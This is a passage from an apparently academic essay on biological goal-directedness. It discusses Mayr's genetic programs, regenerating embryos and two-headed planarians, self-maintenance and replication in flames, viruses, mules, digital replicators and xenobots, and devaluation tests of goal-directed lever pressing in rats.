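Nagel gave the knee-jerk as an example of a programmed reflex without a goal. Mayr answered that some reflexes do have goals, such as the blink that protects the eye when something approaches it. He thought the knee-jerk was probably an irrelevant property of certain nerves, much as the sound of the heart is irrelevant to pumping blood.

This answer changes the test, because if control by a program makes a process goal-directed, it shouldn't matter whether the process is useful. Mayr could have defended the knee-jerk more directly. The doctor's hammer stretches a muscle in the thigh, which makes the muscle contract. When someone is standing and a knee starts to give way, the same reflex helps to oppose the stretch. The hammer triggers the reflex when the knee isn't giving way, much as a candle near a thermostat can turn off the heating in a cold room. Nagel's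 example therefore lacks persistence only because the doctor taps the knee of someone who is sitting down.

Clocks raise another problem, because a clock's hands turn as a spring unwinds, and the spring follows physical laws as automatically as hot iron cools. Okasha reports Nagel's argument that, to be consistent, Mayr would have to classify clocks as teleomatic, although he wanted to count them as goal-directed. Mayr originally extended "teleonomic" to artefacts, including loaded dice, but in 1992 he withdrew this and described artefacts as mere analogues of goal-directed things.

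That deals with the clock but not with machines that literally run programs. Mayr also says that a program's origin is irrelevant, and that biological programs are strictly equivalent to those of information theory. A torpedo with an onboard computer has a program in this sense. Mayr can exclude it only by adding a condition, such as Bogdan's requirement of self-maintenance.

Nagel also found it hard to tell open programs from closed ones, which matters in cases like birdsong. A young male zebra finch learns his song from his father and practises it thousands of times, while in some other species a genetic program directs the song. Hill and colleagues object that defining goal-directedness as requiring a genetic program rules out explanations that biologists should be free to investigate.

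Mayr can say that the finch has an open program. But the more kinds of program he allows, the less it means to say that a process has one. He also concedes that biologists infer a program from what the organism does. Nagel's argument from observation did not rule out defining goal-directedness by hidden programs, but a program known only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain doesn't explain much. It would help to interfere with a candidate program and see whether the endpoint changes.

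### What DNA specifies

DNA is the obvious candidate for an internal program, but several biologists and philosophers share Okasha's doubts about calling it one. Some stretches of DNA specify the order of amino acids in proteins, and others affect when and where cells make those proteins, but none describes a face or a leg. In 1990, Henri Atlan and Moshe Koppel argued that DNA may be more like data, with the rest of the cell acting as the program that processes it. That year, the biologist Frederik Nijhout argued that genes supply the materials for development, in response to other signals, more than they control it. Nearly all the cells in a body also have the same DNA, so DNA alone can't explain why one becomes a nerve cell and another a skin cell.

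A defender of genetic programs can answer some of this. A computer program also does nothing without a computer, and it can contain conditional instructions. Perhaps each cell runs the same program, which includes instructions like "if the neighbouring cells release this chemical, make that protein". Cells in different places would then do different things.

This is probably the best version of the idea, but it gives up part of Mayr's claim that a program contains a blueprint of the goal as well as instructions for using it. Conditional rules can produce a face without containing a description of one. They also produce many things nobody would call goals, such as the wrinkles on an elbow. If nothing in the program marks out the endpoint, we have to identify the goal some other way.

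### Half an embryo

In 1888, the embryologist Wilhelm Roux used a hot needle to kill one cell of a two-cell frog embryo. The other cell developed into half an embryo, which suggested that each cell could make only its own part of the body.

Hans Driesch tested this on sea urchins in 1891. He shook two-cell embryos in sea water until some split into separate cells. At first each cell divided as if its partner were still there, forming an open hemisphere, and Driesch expected to see half a larva. The next morning he found complete, swimming embryos that were smaller than usual, and some later became complete larvae. A larva with half the usual material but the usual proportions would be about four-fifths of the usual length, since the cube root of a half is 0.79.

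Roux's frog eggs had apparently formed half-embryos because he left the dead cell in place. When J. F. McClendon removed one of the two cells in 1910, the other could form a whole embryo.

Under the soft conditions, the sea urchin embryo is plastic because it can form a complete larva from half the usual starting material as well as from all of it, and persistent because it recovers from losing half of itself. Driesch eventually concluded that no physical mechanism could do this, because cutting a machine in two does not produce two smaller working machines. He therefore believed that a non-physical factor, which he called *entelechy*, directed development.

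The program account has a much better explanation. Both cells have a complete copy of the DNA, so each still has the full instructions after they are separated. This is a success for Mayr's side, and it removes the main reason to believe in entelechies.

Still, a cell's DNA doesn't settle what the cell will make. Each of the two cells makes half a larva if they stay together but a whole one if they separate. The DNA is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the presence of the other cell. What a cell makes also depends on which part of the egg it came from. If an experimenter separates the top four cells from the bottom four at the eight-cell stage, the top four usually form only a hollow ball, although each has all the DNA. The upper and lower parts of the egg contain different material, and the top cells lack something that the bottom cells have.

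Mayr could accept this, since he quotes with approval the cell biologist E. B. Wilson, who wrote in 1925 that cleavage depends on an "underlying organization of the egg" that exists beforehand. But he would then have to count at least the whole egg as the program.

### Faces that rearrange themselves

Later stages of growth can also correct themselves. Russell pointed out that a newt regrows a severed leg and that the growth stops when the leg is whole. In his account of wound healing, the tissue underneath contracts while skin cells spread over the surface. If something prevents one process, the other speeds up and the wound closes in the normal time. Bodies also stop repairing themselves when someone else completes the repair. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells, but if an experimenter quickly replaces the blood, the rabbit doesn't make extra cells.

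A growing body might still follow a fixed list of movements, with a few safeguards. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin tested this idea on tadpole faces. A frog's face changes a great deal as it grows, and its parts move to new positions. The researchers caused facial defects in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, then measured the shapes and positions of the facial structures as the tadpoles grew.

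Over the first few months, the misplaced jaws and gill arches moved in ways that differed significantly from their normal movements, and their shapes and positions became largely normal. If every part had simply made its usual movement, the defects would have remained. For example, a jaw that started 0.4 millimetres too far to the left would still be 0.4 millimetres too far to the left after moving forward as usual. The researchers suggested that facial structures somehow measure where they are relative to nearby organs and adjust.

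In 2019, Kaylinnette Pinet and colleagues found that tadpoles could improve their deformed faces by remodelling their cartilage before metamorphosis, the change from tadpole to frog. Several kinds of disturbance had caused the deformities.

The tadpoles are good evidence for goal-directedness of the soft kind. They also illustrate Mayr's distinction between setting a goal and reaching it. Feedback presumably moves the jaw, but something has to determine where it stops. The tadpole's DNA could determine this, because the experiment changed where the parts started and not where they ended up. To find out whether anything else can set the endpoint, we need a case where the endpoint changes and the DNA doesn't.

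### A worm with two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the remaining piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. The two wounds therefore have to develop differently, even though the cells around them have the same DNA.

The difference depends partly on *gap junctions*, channels through which ions and small molecules pass from one cell to the next. In 2010, Néstor Oviedo and colleagues reported that interfering with these channels and with the worm's nerve cords could make the worm grow a head, with a brain, in place of a tail. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms again without further treatment, the worms regrew two heads.

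In a 2017 follow-up, Fallon Durant and colleagues kept middle pieces of the planarian *Dugesia japonica* for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, and then put them in plain water. About a quarter of the pieces grew into worms with two heads, and nearly all the others looked normal.

The octanol seems to have altered all the worms, including those that looked normal. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms in plain water, again about a quarter became two-headed. If the octanol had worked on only some worms, almost none of the normal-looking ones should have grown a second head, just as with untreated worms. It seems that each treated worm had about a one in four chance of growing two heads whenever it regenerated. If that chance never changed, only about 32% of the worms would grow back with one head four times in a row, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.

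Before the second cut, the altered worms matched untreated worms in tissue structure, stem cell distribution and the activity of the main genes that distinguish head from tail. But they differed in the pattern of voltages across cell membranes along the body. By changing this pattern with another drug, the researchers could get two-headed worms to regenerate with one head again.

A two-headed worm may stay two-headed for a fairly simple reason. In an ordinary worm, a wound that faces the head end regrows a head. In a two-headed worm, both ends are head ends, so cutting off either head leaves a wound that regrows one. The worm would need only a local sense of direction in its tissue, not a stored plan of its whole body. But this doesn't explain why a quarter of the worms that looked normal, with one head and one tail, grew a second head after the next cut.

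Genes still matter. In 2008, several research groups produced two-headed planarians by suppressing the gene for a protein called β-catenin. But octanol doesn't change the worm's DNA, so the same DNA is compatible with two endpoints, and the worm can restore either one.

### A mistake or a new goal

The soft definition implies that the two-headed worm has a new goal, because it grows back two heads after a disturbance, just as an ordinary worm grows back one head and one tail.

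Some outcomes still count as mistakes under this definition. In 2015, Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues treated pieces of another planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, with octanol. Some of the pieces grew heads shaped like those of other species, but over the following weeks the heads changed back to their usual shape. Because the worms corrected the new shape, a follower of Nagel can call it an error. If a worm never corrects a second head, the head can't count as an error in this sense, even if it is bad for the worm.

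The worms that looked normal are a harder case. On the counterfactual form of the soft definition, their goal is whatever they would restore if someone cut them, but they would sometimes restore one head and sometimes two. One could say that they are directed towards having at least one head rather than any particular number. But then their goal would differ from an untreated worm's even while both lie uncut in a dish, doing exactly the same things.

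Under a program definition, whether the two-headed worm is reaching its goal depends on where the program is and what it specifies. If the program is in the DNA and specifies one head, the worm is failing to reach its goal. If the altered voltage pattern is a somatic program, the worm is reaching a new goal. If the program is a set of conditional rules that can lead to either body, we can't tell until we know which outcome is the goal. Mayr's examples support the view that the worm has a new goal. A gosling that hatches in front of a person will follow that person, and Mayr would presumably say that experience had filled in its open program in an unusual way. Octanol may have changed the worm's program in a similar way.

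This answer is too broad because almost any state of a system can determine what happens next. The temperature of a piece of hot iron exists before the iron cools and affects how long the cooling takes. Mayr would rightly say that temperature isn't coded information, but nobody has shown that the voltage pattern is a code for two heads either. The main reason to treat the pattern as more than an ordinary physical cause is that the worm restores the endpoint the pattern leads to. A defender who relies on that reason is using the soft conditions to find the program.

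Hill and colleagues offer a way to judge the worm without first locating a program. They argue that building a structure has its own standard of correctness. A bird has to judge the shape of its nest before it can see whether its chicks survive, so if it corrects mistakes while building, it must use some internal standard. In young zebra finches, certain nerve cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, are more active when the bird's song comes closer to his father's. A mistake is a departure from the standard, though the final test of the standard is whether the finished structure works in the animal's environment.

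Hill and colleagues apply similar reasoning to diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy had argued that Nagel would have to say the goal of this behaviour is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections. The immune system attacks the wrong target because molecules on the body's own cells are indistinguishable from the markers of an infection.

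On this approach, the first extra head was probably a mistake. Octanol interrupted the signals that normally distinguish the two ends of the worm, and the wound at the back grew a head, as a wound at the front normally would. The extra heads that grow after later cuts are harder to call mistakes, because the worm is back in plain water, its gap junctions are working, and its altered tissue now produces them. If the worm has an internal standard, these later heads meet it, and they are better described as the result of an early mistake that changed the standard.

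Whether the new standard is bad depends on how it affects the worm. *Dugesia japonica* often reproduces by gripping a surface with its tail and pulling until it tears in two, and each part then regrows what is missing. A worm with a head at each end has no tail to grip with, so it may reproduce less easily unless someone cuts it. For Bogdan, this would be the important fact, because the worm's goal would still be to maintain and replicate itself, and the second head would be a poor means to that goal.

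## Flames, viruses and mules: self-maintenance and replication taken separately

Read strictly, Bogdan's definition requires a goal-directed system to run programs that both maintain and replicate it. A flatworm with a head at each end can still feed and heal, but it may seldom reproduce. Ordinary organisms maintain and replicate themselves, so they can't help us decide whether both are necessary. Systems that have some of these features without the others are more useful.

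The last three rows of the table below describe artificial systems. Avida is a simulated world of programs that copy themselves. The "soup" is a large collection of short random programs that can overwrite one another. Xenobots are swimming clusters of frog cells. DNA counts as a program in the table, despite the doubts about calling it one.

| System | Internal program | Self-maintenance | Replication | Soft conditions |
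|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | Yes, while the wax lasts | Spreads, but passes nothing on | Yes |
| Hurricane | No | Yes, over warm water | No | Yes |
| Virus outside a cell | Yes | No | Only once inside a cell | No |
| Mule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worker honeybee | Yes | Yes, until she stings | Rarely or never | Yes |
| Person past childbearing | Yes | Yes | No longer | Yes |
| Avida program | Yes | Hardly | Yes | In part |
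| Replicator in the soup | Yes | No | Yes | Plastic, not persistent |
| Xenobot | Yes | Yes, for up to two weeks | Up to four generations, with help | For its shape only |

### Flames and storms

The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which rises up the wick, turns into vapour and burns, producing more heat. The hot gas also rises and draws in fresh air from below. The flame is persistent, because it soon straightens if a draught bends it, and plastic, because it settles at about the same height whether someone lights it with a match or a blowtorch. A hurricane keeps itself going in a similar way over warm sea water. Water evaporates, rises and condenses, which releases heat and warms the air in the core. The warm air lowers the pressure at the surface, so more air flows in, and the stronger wind evaporates more water.

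Neither has an internal program. Bogdan requires a program to maintain the system that runs it, and the flame uses up the wick and the wax, so they don't meet his requirement. Someone who treated the whole candle as the system could still call them a program, because they exist before the flame and largely determine its size.

Organisational theorists hold that a system can contribute to its own existence without having closure of constraints, in which the working parts of a system depend on one another for their existence. A candle flame produces the current of rising air that feeds it, but if that current is a constraint, it is the only one the flame makes. The candle maker makes the wick that channels the fuel.

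The philosopher Mark Bickhard calls a candle flame *self-maintenant*, and thinks its heat already has a function for it, because the flame depends on the heat. He puts a bacterium in a higher class because it can switch between ways of maintaining itself. If contributing to one's own existence creates goals, it is hard to see why two constraints should be enough and one should not. Even if two are required, a hurricane may have them. Its warm core keeps the winds turning by lowering the pressure, and the turning winds keep the core's heat from spreading out.

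Bich answers that the pattern in such a system is an effect of the process and plays no part in explaining it, and that these systems depend entirely on outside conditions. He also allows that whether they constrain themselves is still an empirical question. This answer is not very convincing for hurricanes, since meteorologists do explain a storm's growth partly by its existing winds, and plants depend on outside conditions too. Bich's requirement of regulation is a better reason to separate hurricanes from bacteria. A bacterium that runs short of food changes what it does, whereas a hurricane over cooling water still goes wherever the surrounding winds carry it.

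Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) add in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* that self-organising processes undermine themselves. A whirlpool or a convection cell uses up the difference in energy that drives it, and does so faster as it becomes more organised. A hurricane that stays in one place, for example, stirs up cold water from below and weakens.

*The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the Brussels research centre CLEA, treats survival as the primary goal and doesn't require replication. But it doesn't count convection cells as effectively goal-directed, because they are so fragile that a slightly smaller temperature difference may destroy one. Fragility is a weaker reason to exclude hurricanes, which can cross an island and strengthen again on the other side. To exclude them, the paper would have to rely on its further requirement that a system *actively* counter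 disturbances, and would need to explain what that involves.

Flames also seem to replicate, since one candle can light a hundred others. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) distinguish replication from spreading of the kind seen when red dye colours a glass of water. They study cellular automata, which are simulated grids whose cells change according to fixed local rules. They count a pattern as replicating only if it is bounded, changes over time and gives rise to any number of copies that change in the same way. A flame in a shop full of candles would arguably meet a similar condition.

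A flame contains no description of itself. The height and colour of a new flame depend on the new candle, not on the flame that lit it. John von Neumann included such a description in the self-replicating machine he designed in the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The machine used the description twice, first as instructions for building its offspring and then as a text to copy into the offspring.

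Having a program doesn't guarantee replication either. Cotler and colleagues built a cellular automaton that can perform any computation but can't support replicating patterns. Its computing elements halt when they come near one another or enter one another's territory, so none can pass on what is needed to build another.

### Viruses

A virus has a program but doesn't maintain itself. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a simple one as a protein shell around a strand of DNA or RNA. Inside a cell the shell opens, and the cell copies the strand and makes shell proteins from it as if it were the cell's own. The proteins then assemble around the new strands. The cell supplies the energy, raw materials and machinery.

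Outside a cell, a virus particle neither feeds nor repairs itself. It may last a long time, but only passively, as a pebble does. It drifts without correcting its course until it happens to touch a suitable cell. Both definitions therefore exclude it, even though viruses evolve as readily as living things.

The biologist Patrick Forterre has argued that the virus particle is more like a seed, and that the virus proper is the infected cell. The infected cell uses energy, runs the viral program and produces more viruses, so it is a much better candidate for goal-directedness. But Bogdan's definition leaves open whether the system is the particle or the cell, and whether a virus counts as goal-directed depends on that choice.

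### Animals that leave no offspring

Nearly all mules are sterile because their 63 chromosomes don't pair up properly when eggs or sperm form. A thirsty mule will still walk round a fallen tree to reach a stream. The judgement that it is trying to reach the water is as certain as Bedau's judgement that a woodpecker is hunting for grubs, but a strict reading of the hard definition excludes the mule. The same reading excludes a woman after the menopause and most worker honeybees.

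Bogdan could reply that his programs have to replicate "an internal structure", which need not mean the whole organism. A mule's DNA is an internal structure, and the mule's body copies it whenever a cell divides. But in this sense the mule replicates just by replacing its skin and blood, so the replication requirement adds almost nothing to self-maintenance.

We could keep a real requirement of replication by applying it to the lineage or kind. An organism would then qualify if it ran programs of a sort that replicate, even if it left no offspring. This easily covers the worker bee and the woman. The mule is harder to cover because it doesn't come from a line of mules, so the relevant kind has to be broad enough to include horses and donkeys.

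A larger problem is that an individual's goals now depend on other individuals. Suppose a laboratory built a new type of cell that could feed and swim but not divide. It would have no goals at first, but would acquire them without changing if the laboratory later built a version that could divide. Bich also reports an objection to evolutionary accounts of purpose, which likewise start from lineages. A lineage continues only because individual organisms keep themselves alive and reproduce, so these accounts seem to presuppose the goal-directedness they are meant to explain.

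Another way to repair the replication condition is to count help given to relatives. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping when *rb > c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene by descent. A worker bee who raises her sisters helps to replicate the genes she shares with them.

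Honeybee sisters with the same father have a relatedness of 0.75, because a male bee has only one set of genes and gives all of it to every daughter. But a queen may mate with a dozen males. If each fathers an equal share of the workers, average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5/12, or about 0.29. How far a worker met the condition would then depend on how many mates her mother had, which is irrelevant to whether she is looking for a flower. Workers also sometimes drift into a neighbouring hive, where they may help to raise unrelated bees. A worker who did so would stop being goal-directed on arrival, even though she behaved exactly as she had at home. The repair also does little for the mule, since its drinking need not benefit any horse or donkey.

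The simplest repair is to drop the replication requirement, as Bich and CLEA do. The mule, the bee and the woman then all qualify. But behaviour that serves reproduction at the expense of the body becomes harder to explain. In many species of octopus, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. If her only goal were to maintain herself, this would be a failure. A honeybee that stings a mammal presents the same problem, because the barbs catch in the skin and the sting tears out of her body, killing her.

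Bogdan could change "and" to "or", so that a program would have to maintain the system or replicate it. This would cover the mule and the octopus, but it would also admit computer programs that only copy themselves.

### Programs that copy themselves

In Avida, each program is a loop of instructions that runs on its own simulated processor. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started 50 populations from a 50-instruction program that could already replicate, copying itself one instruction at a time with occasional errors. Running an instruction used a unit of energy, and a program could gain extra energy by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and marks every position where they match.

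The original program could perform none of the nine operations, but 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the most common final program descended from the original through many thousands of generations, 344 of which introduced mutations. That program had 83 instructions and performed all nine operations.

The programs in these experiments copied themselves, but the researchers had written the first one. The environment strongly influenced the direction of change. In the 23 populations, 20 of the mutations that first produced EQU would have harmed the program if EQU had not been rewarded. Avida programs hardly maintain themselves, because they use energy to run and copy instructions, whereas a cell needs it just to stay intact.

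Such programs can evolve fairly flexible behaviour. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) put digital organisms in environments where past experience was useful for deciding how to act. Organisms in one population evolved a way to count their steps.

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a replicator. They filled a soup with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in pairs, executed each pair as a single program and separated them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other, so execution often changed both. The computer didn't reward programs for anything, yet in 40% of 1,000 runs of the experiment, replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

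Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another, not because of random mutation. Google researchers, including some of the same people, have since revised this conclusion. In the earlier work, the researchers could detect replicators only after the replicators had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested programs directly by running each one next to random bytes, then running the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, for five rounds. They did this in nine separate chains and checked how much of the program survived.

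On average, the soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs. Drawing bytes completely at random took 29 million programs, but this fell to 450,000 when half of the bytes were instructions. Replicators need interaction to spread, but Knierim and colleagues concluded that random change produces them at least as easily as interaction does, provided the mix of bytes is suitable.

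Their test comes close to a test of plasticity, because a replicator has to produce the same result whatever is next to it. But these replicators aren't persistent. Nothing corrects a copying error or repairs a damaged program, and when a replicator is second in a pair, the first program may destroy it.

The programming language also matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and a variant of it. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 in the variant. A one in 29 million chance is about as small as the chance of guessing three particular bytes, while the chance of guessing 25 is about one in 10⁶⁰. Other replicators may exist, but no replicator appeared in billions of executions. When the researchers put one in by hand, its copies often took over. So although the program does the copying, the rules of its simulated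 world largely determine whether such a program will ever arise.

### Clusters of frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, found a kind of replication that depends far more on the surroundings. They took stem cells from early embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that made them swim. The researchers then put 12 of these balls, called xenobots, into a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. The swimming xenobots pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and over five days piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimming balls. No new balls formed without xenobots in the dish.

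In four of five trials the process stopped after one generation, and in the fifth it stopped after two. Each generation was smaller, until the offspring were too small to swim. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to search a simulation for better shapes, and built the C-shaped one it found by cutting and sculpting living xenobots. Three trials with this shape produced two, three and four generations. (A fungal infection ended the shortest.)

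People carried out much of the replication process. After each round they moved the offspring to a clean dish, then chose the 12 largest for the next round and provided new loose cells. The xenobots also inherited very little. C-shaped parents, like round ones, had round offspring. Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* notes that reproducing organisms usually give some of their own material to their offspring, whereas xenobots gather cells that are already there. The DNA in a new xenobot therefore comes from the loose cells, which got it from frogs. In this respect a xenobot resembles a flame lighting a second candle. The resemblance is only partial, because trials with larger first offspring tended to produce more generations.

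Kriegman and colleagues point out that theories of self-replicating machines usually assume a blueprint, a copier, a constructor and a controller, and that xenobots have no parts that clearly correspond to these. Xenobot cells have a program in the sense that any frog cell does, but that program evolved to make frogs.

Xenobots are better at maintaining themselves. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* reports that when Blackiston and colleagues cut them about halfway through with a scalpel, the wounds closed within 15 minutes and the xenobots became round again. Under the soft conditions, then, a round shape is a goal state, but a pile of loose cells isn't, because there's no evidence that a xenobot changes course to complete one. Xenobots don't feed, though, so after 10 to 14 days they use up the energy stored in the egg and fall apart.

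### Why theorists joined the two conditions

Although self-maintenance and replication can easily occur separately, the biologist Stuart Kauffman joined them in his book *Investigations* (2000) because he wanted to know what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. He proposed that such a system, an *autonomous agent*, must be able to reproduce itself and to carry out at least one work cycle. A work cycle is a series of steps that uses a source of energy to do work and then returns to its starting point, as in a steam engine.

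Kauffman's definition requires both work cycles and self-reproduction, since either can occur without the other. A steam engine completes work cycles, but none of the work goes into making steam engines. A replicating molecule can copy itself through a reaction that runs downhill in energy, without doing any work to keep itself supplied. An autonomous agent does work that helps to produce more agents. The definition excludes the mule as a whole without mentioning a program, although many of the mule's cells satisfy it.

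Deacon's *autogen*, a hypothetical structure simpler than a cell, shows how maintenance and replication could begin as a single ability. It combines two self-organising processes. In the first, two catalysts each speed up the production of the other from simpler molecules. On its own, this process accelerates until it runs short of raw materials and the catalysts drift apart. In the second, shell molecules join into a closed container, much as a crystal grows. This process also tends to stop early, because it removes shell molecules from the surrounding liquid.

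Now suppose that making the catalysts produces shell molecules as a by-product. Shells then grow best where the catalysts are most active, and tend to enclose some of them. A closed shell keeps the catalysts together and stops the reaction before the raw materials run out. If the shell breaks where there are raw materials, the catalysts become active again, make more shell molecules and close the gap. If they make more shell molecules than one shell needs, the same process may produce two autogens, so repair and replication differ only in the amount of material.

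Deacon and García-Valdecasas say that an autogen is directed towards a target, whereas a whirlpool merely runs until it has used up what drives it. An autogen can rebuild both its catalysts and its shell, which is a good reason to treat it as maintaining itself rather than merely stopping when it closes. Hot embers buried in their own ash also stop before their fuel runs out, because the ash slows the burning and saves fuel for when someone rakes them, but they can't make more wood. The autogen maintains itself without a separate program, and its only "description" of itself is the way its parts depend on one another. If it is goal-directed, Bogdan's requirement of a program is too strong, unless that dependence counts as a program.

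Deacon and García-Valdecasas also think that natural selection can't be the source of the most basic goals. Selection requires organisms to produce more variants than can survive, and producing them takes work, which a metabolism has to supply. Bogdan takes a similar view, quoting the biologist Lynn Margulis's remark that natural selection is an editor and not an author.

### Goal-directedness or life

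The first goal-directed systems probably had to both maintain and replicate themselves. If they had only maintained themselves, they would have left no descendants for selection to improve, and an accident would eventually have destroyed them. But it doesn't follow that every goal-directed system must do both. Growth and repair lead directly to replication in an autogen or a bacterium, whereas most of a mule's body grows and repairs itself even though the cells that should make eggs or sperm fail.

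Self-maintenance and replication together look more like a definition of life than of goal-directedness. In the 1990s NASA adopted a well-known definition of life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". It combines the same two elements, adds inherited variation, and faces the same objection, since a single mule is alive but can't evolve. Biologists usually reply that the definition applies to populations. That reply is reasonable for life but less so for goals, because the individual mule, not the population, wants the water.

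Bogdan might not mind the comparison. He writes of "other forms of goal-directed life" and treats biological goals as one case of something that self-organising, self-reproducing systems have in general. But if having goals and being alive are the same thing, saying that organisms have goals because they are programmed to maintain and replicate themselves comes close to saying that they have goals because they are alive.

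Being alive and being goal-directed also differ. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years with its DNA intact and almost no chemical activity. Most biologists would call it alive, but it isn't pursuing anything, any more than Mayr's torpedo is while in storage. Goals can also change from one minute to the next. When a mule has drunk enough and turns from the trough to the hay, its needs help explain the change, but its inability to replicate can't, because that stayed the same throughout.

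## A rat pressing a lever: goals that are represented in advance

When a thirsty mule walks round a fallen tree to reach a stream, it probably expects to find water there. Neither the hard nor the soft definition requires it to expect anything. Psychologists who study animal behaviour often do, because they use "goal-directed" in a narrower sense. For them, an action is goal-directed only if the animal performs it because it represents the outcome and wants it. By this standard, as Okasha points out, an insect flying towards a light is not goal-directed, although Mayr and Nagel would both have said it was. (Mayr called the narrower class "purposive".)

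Nobody can see whether an animal represents an outcome. Since about 1980, psychologists have tested for it indirectly, mostly with rats and levers.

### The devaluation test

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and knows that pressing produces it. Or past rewards may have linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, so that the lever now triggers the movement and the food plays no part. Psychologists call the second a *habit*, and for much of the twentieth century many thought that all behaviour of this kind was habit.

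The two explanations make different predictions about a rat that has stopped liking the food. The devaluation test compares them in three steps:

1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for a particular food, such as sugar pellets.
2. Remove the lever, let the rat eat some pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. Repeat this until it refuses the pellets.
3. Bring the lever back, but give no food for pressing it, and count the presses.

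A rat that was pressing to get the pellets should now press less, while a rat that was pressing out of habit should press as much as before, because nothing has weakened the link between the lever and the movement. The rat must get no pellets in step 3, because even a habit would weaken if every press produced something disgusting.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food for free. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets (Perez and Dickinson, *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, 2019). They then used illness to turn one group against the food it had earned and a control group against the free food. In both experiments, the first group pressed the lever less than the control group in a test where pressing no longer produced food. Illness alone can't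 explain this difference, because both groups had been ill and had developed equally strong aversions, though only the first group's aversion was to the food it had earned by pressing.

Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reports that before the test these rats had earned 100 pellets, the first 50 at one press each and the rest at an average of nine presses each. They had therefore pressed the lever about 500 times.

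The rats pressed less afterwards but did not stop. This is puzzling if each press has to be either goal-directed or habitual. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, proposes that wanting the food and responding to the lever are two processes that can influence the same action.

### How pressing becomes a habit

In 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. According to Nelson, some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, at one press per pellet, and Adams then gave half of each group an aversion to the pellets. This significantly reduced pressing among the rats that had earned 100 pellets but made no difference among those that had earned 500. The rats given the aversion in the 500-pellet group also disliked the pellets, since they pressed less once the lever started producing them again.

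Repetition alone doesn't explain the change. In another of Adams's experiments, rats pressed about 500 times but earned only 100 pellets. Rats trained over two days still pressed less after devaluation, but rats trained over ten days did not. In a third experiment, some rats earned 100 pellets and also received many free ones while the lever was out of reach. They too kept pressing after the food was devalued.

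The rule connecting presses to pellets also matters. On a *ratio* schedule, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. If the chance is one in ten, a rat that speeds up from 10 to 20 presses a minute doubles its income from one pellet a minute to two. On an *interval* schedule, a pellet becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. A common formula for the number of pellets per minute is

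Y = B / (tB + a)

where B is the number of presses per minute, t is the average interval in minutes, and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. If t is 0.5 and a is 1, speeding up from 10 to 20 presses a minute raises the income from 1.67 pellets to 1.82, or by only 9%.

In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained on ratio schedules but not in rats trained on interval schedules, even when a press was equally likely to produce food on both. Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat learns what pressing achieves from the correlation between how fast it presses and how fast food arrives. That could also explain the effect of long training, since a rat that always presses at the same speed has little opportunity to notice the correlation. Nelson's experiments fit this explanation, because habits developed as the rats settled into a steady rate.

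Long training doesn't always produce habits, though. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained each rat with more than one action and more than one food, and found that devaluation reduced a well-practised action as much as a less practised one. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), control by the goal appeared to increase with training. Habits are even harder to produce in people in a laboratory. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to produce them by overtraining.

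### Inferring an inner cause

The devaluation test is still a behavioural test, since it measures only lever presses. A follower of Nagel could treat the result as one more fact about what a rat would do in different circumstances. But persistence and plasticity alone would not distinguish a rat pressing out of habit from one that wants sugar, because both will reach the lever from any corner of the box and go back to it if someone nudges them away.

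The test adds a reason to believe that the rat's behaviour has a particular cause. The rat learned in one place that pressing produces pellets and in another that the pellets are disgusting. During the test there are no pellets, and pressing has never been followed by anything unpleasant. To press less, the rat has to combine the two lessons, so something inside it must represent the pellets while they are absent. *E. coli* does badly in a roughly comparable case, since Adler's mutants swam towards galactose even though they got no nourishment from it.

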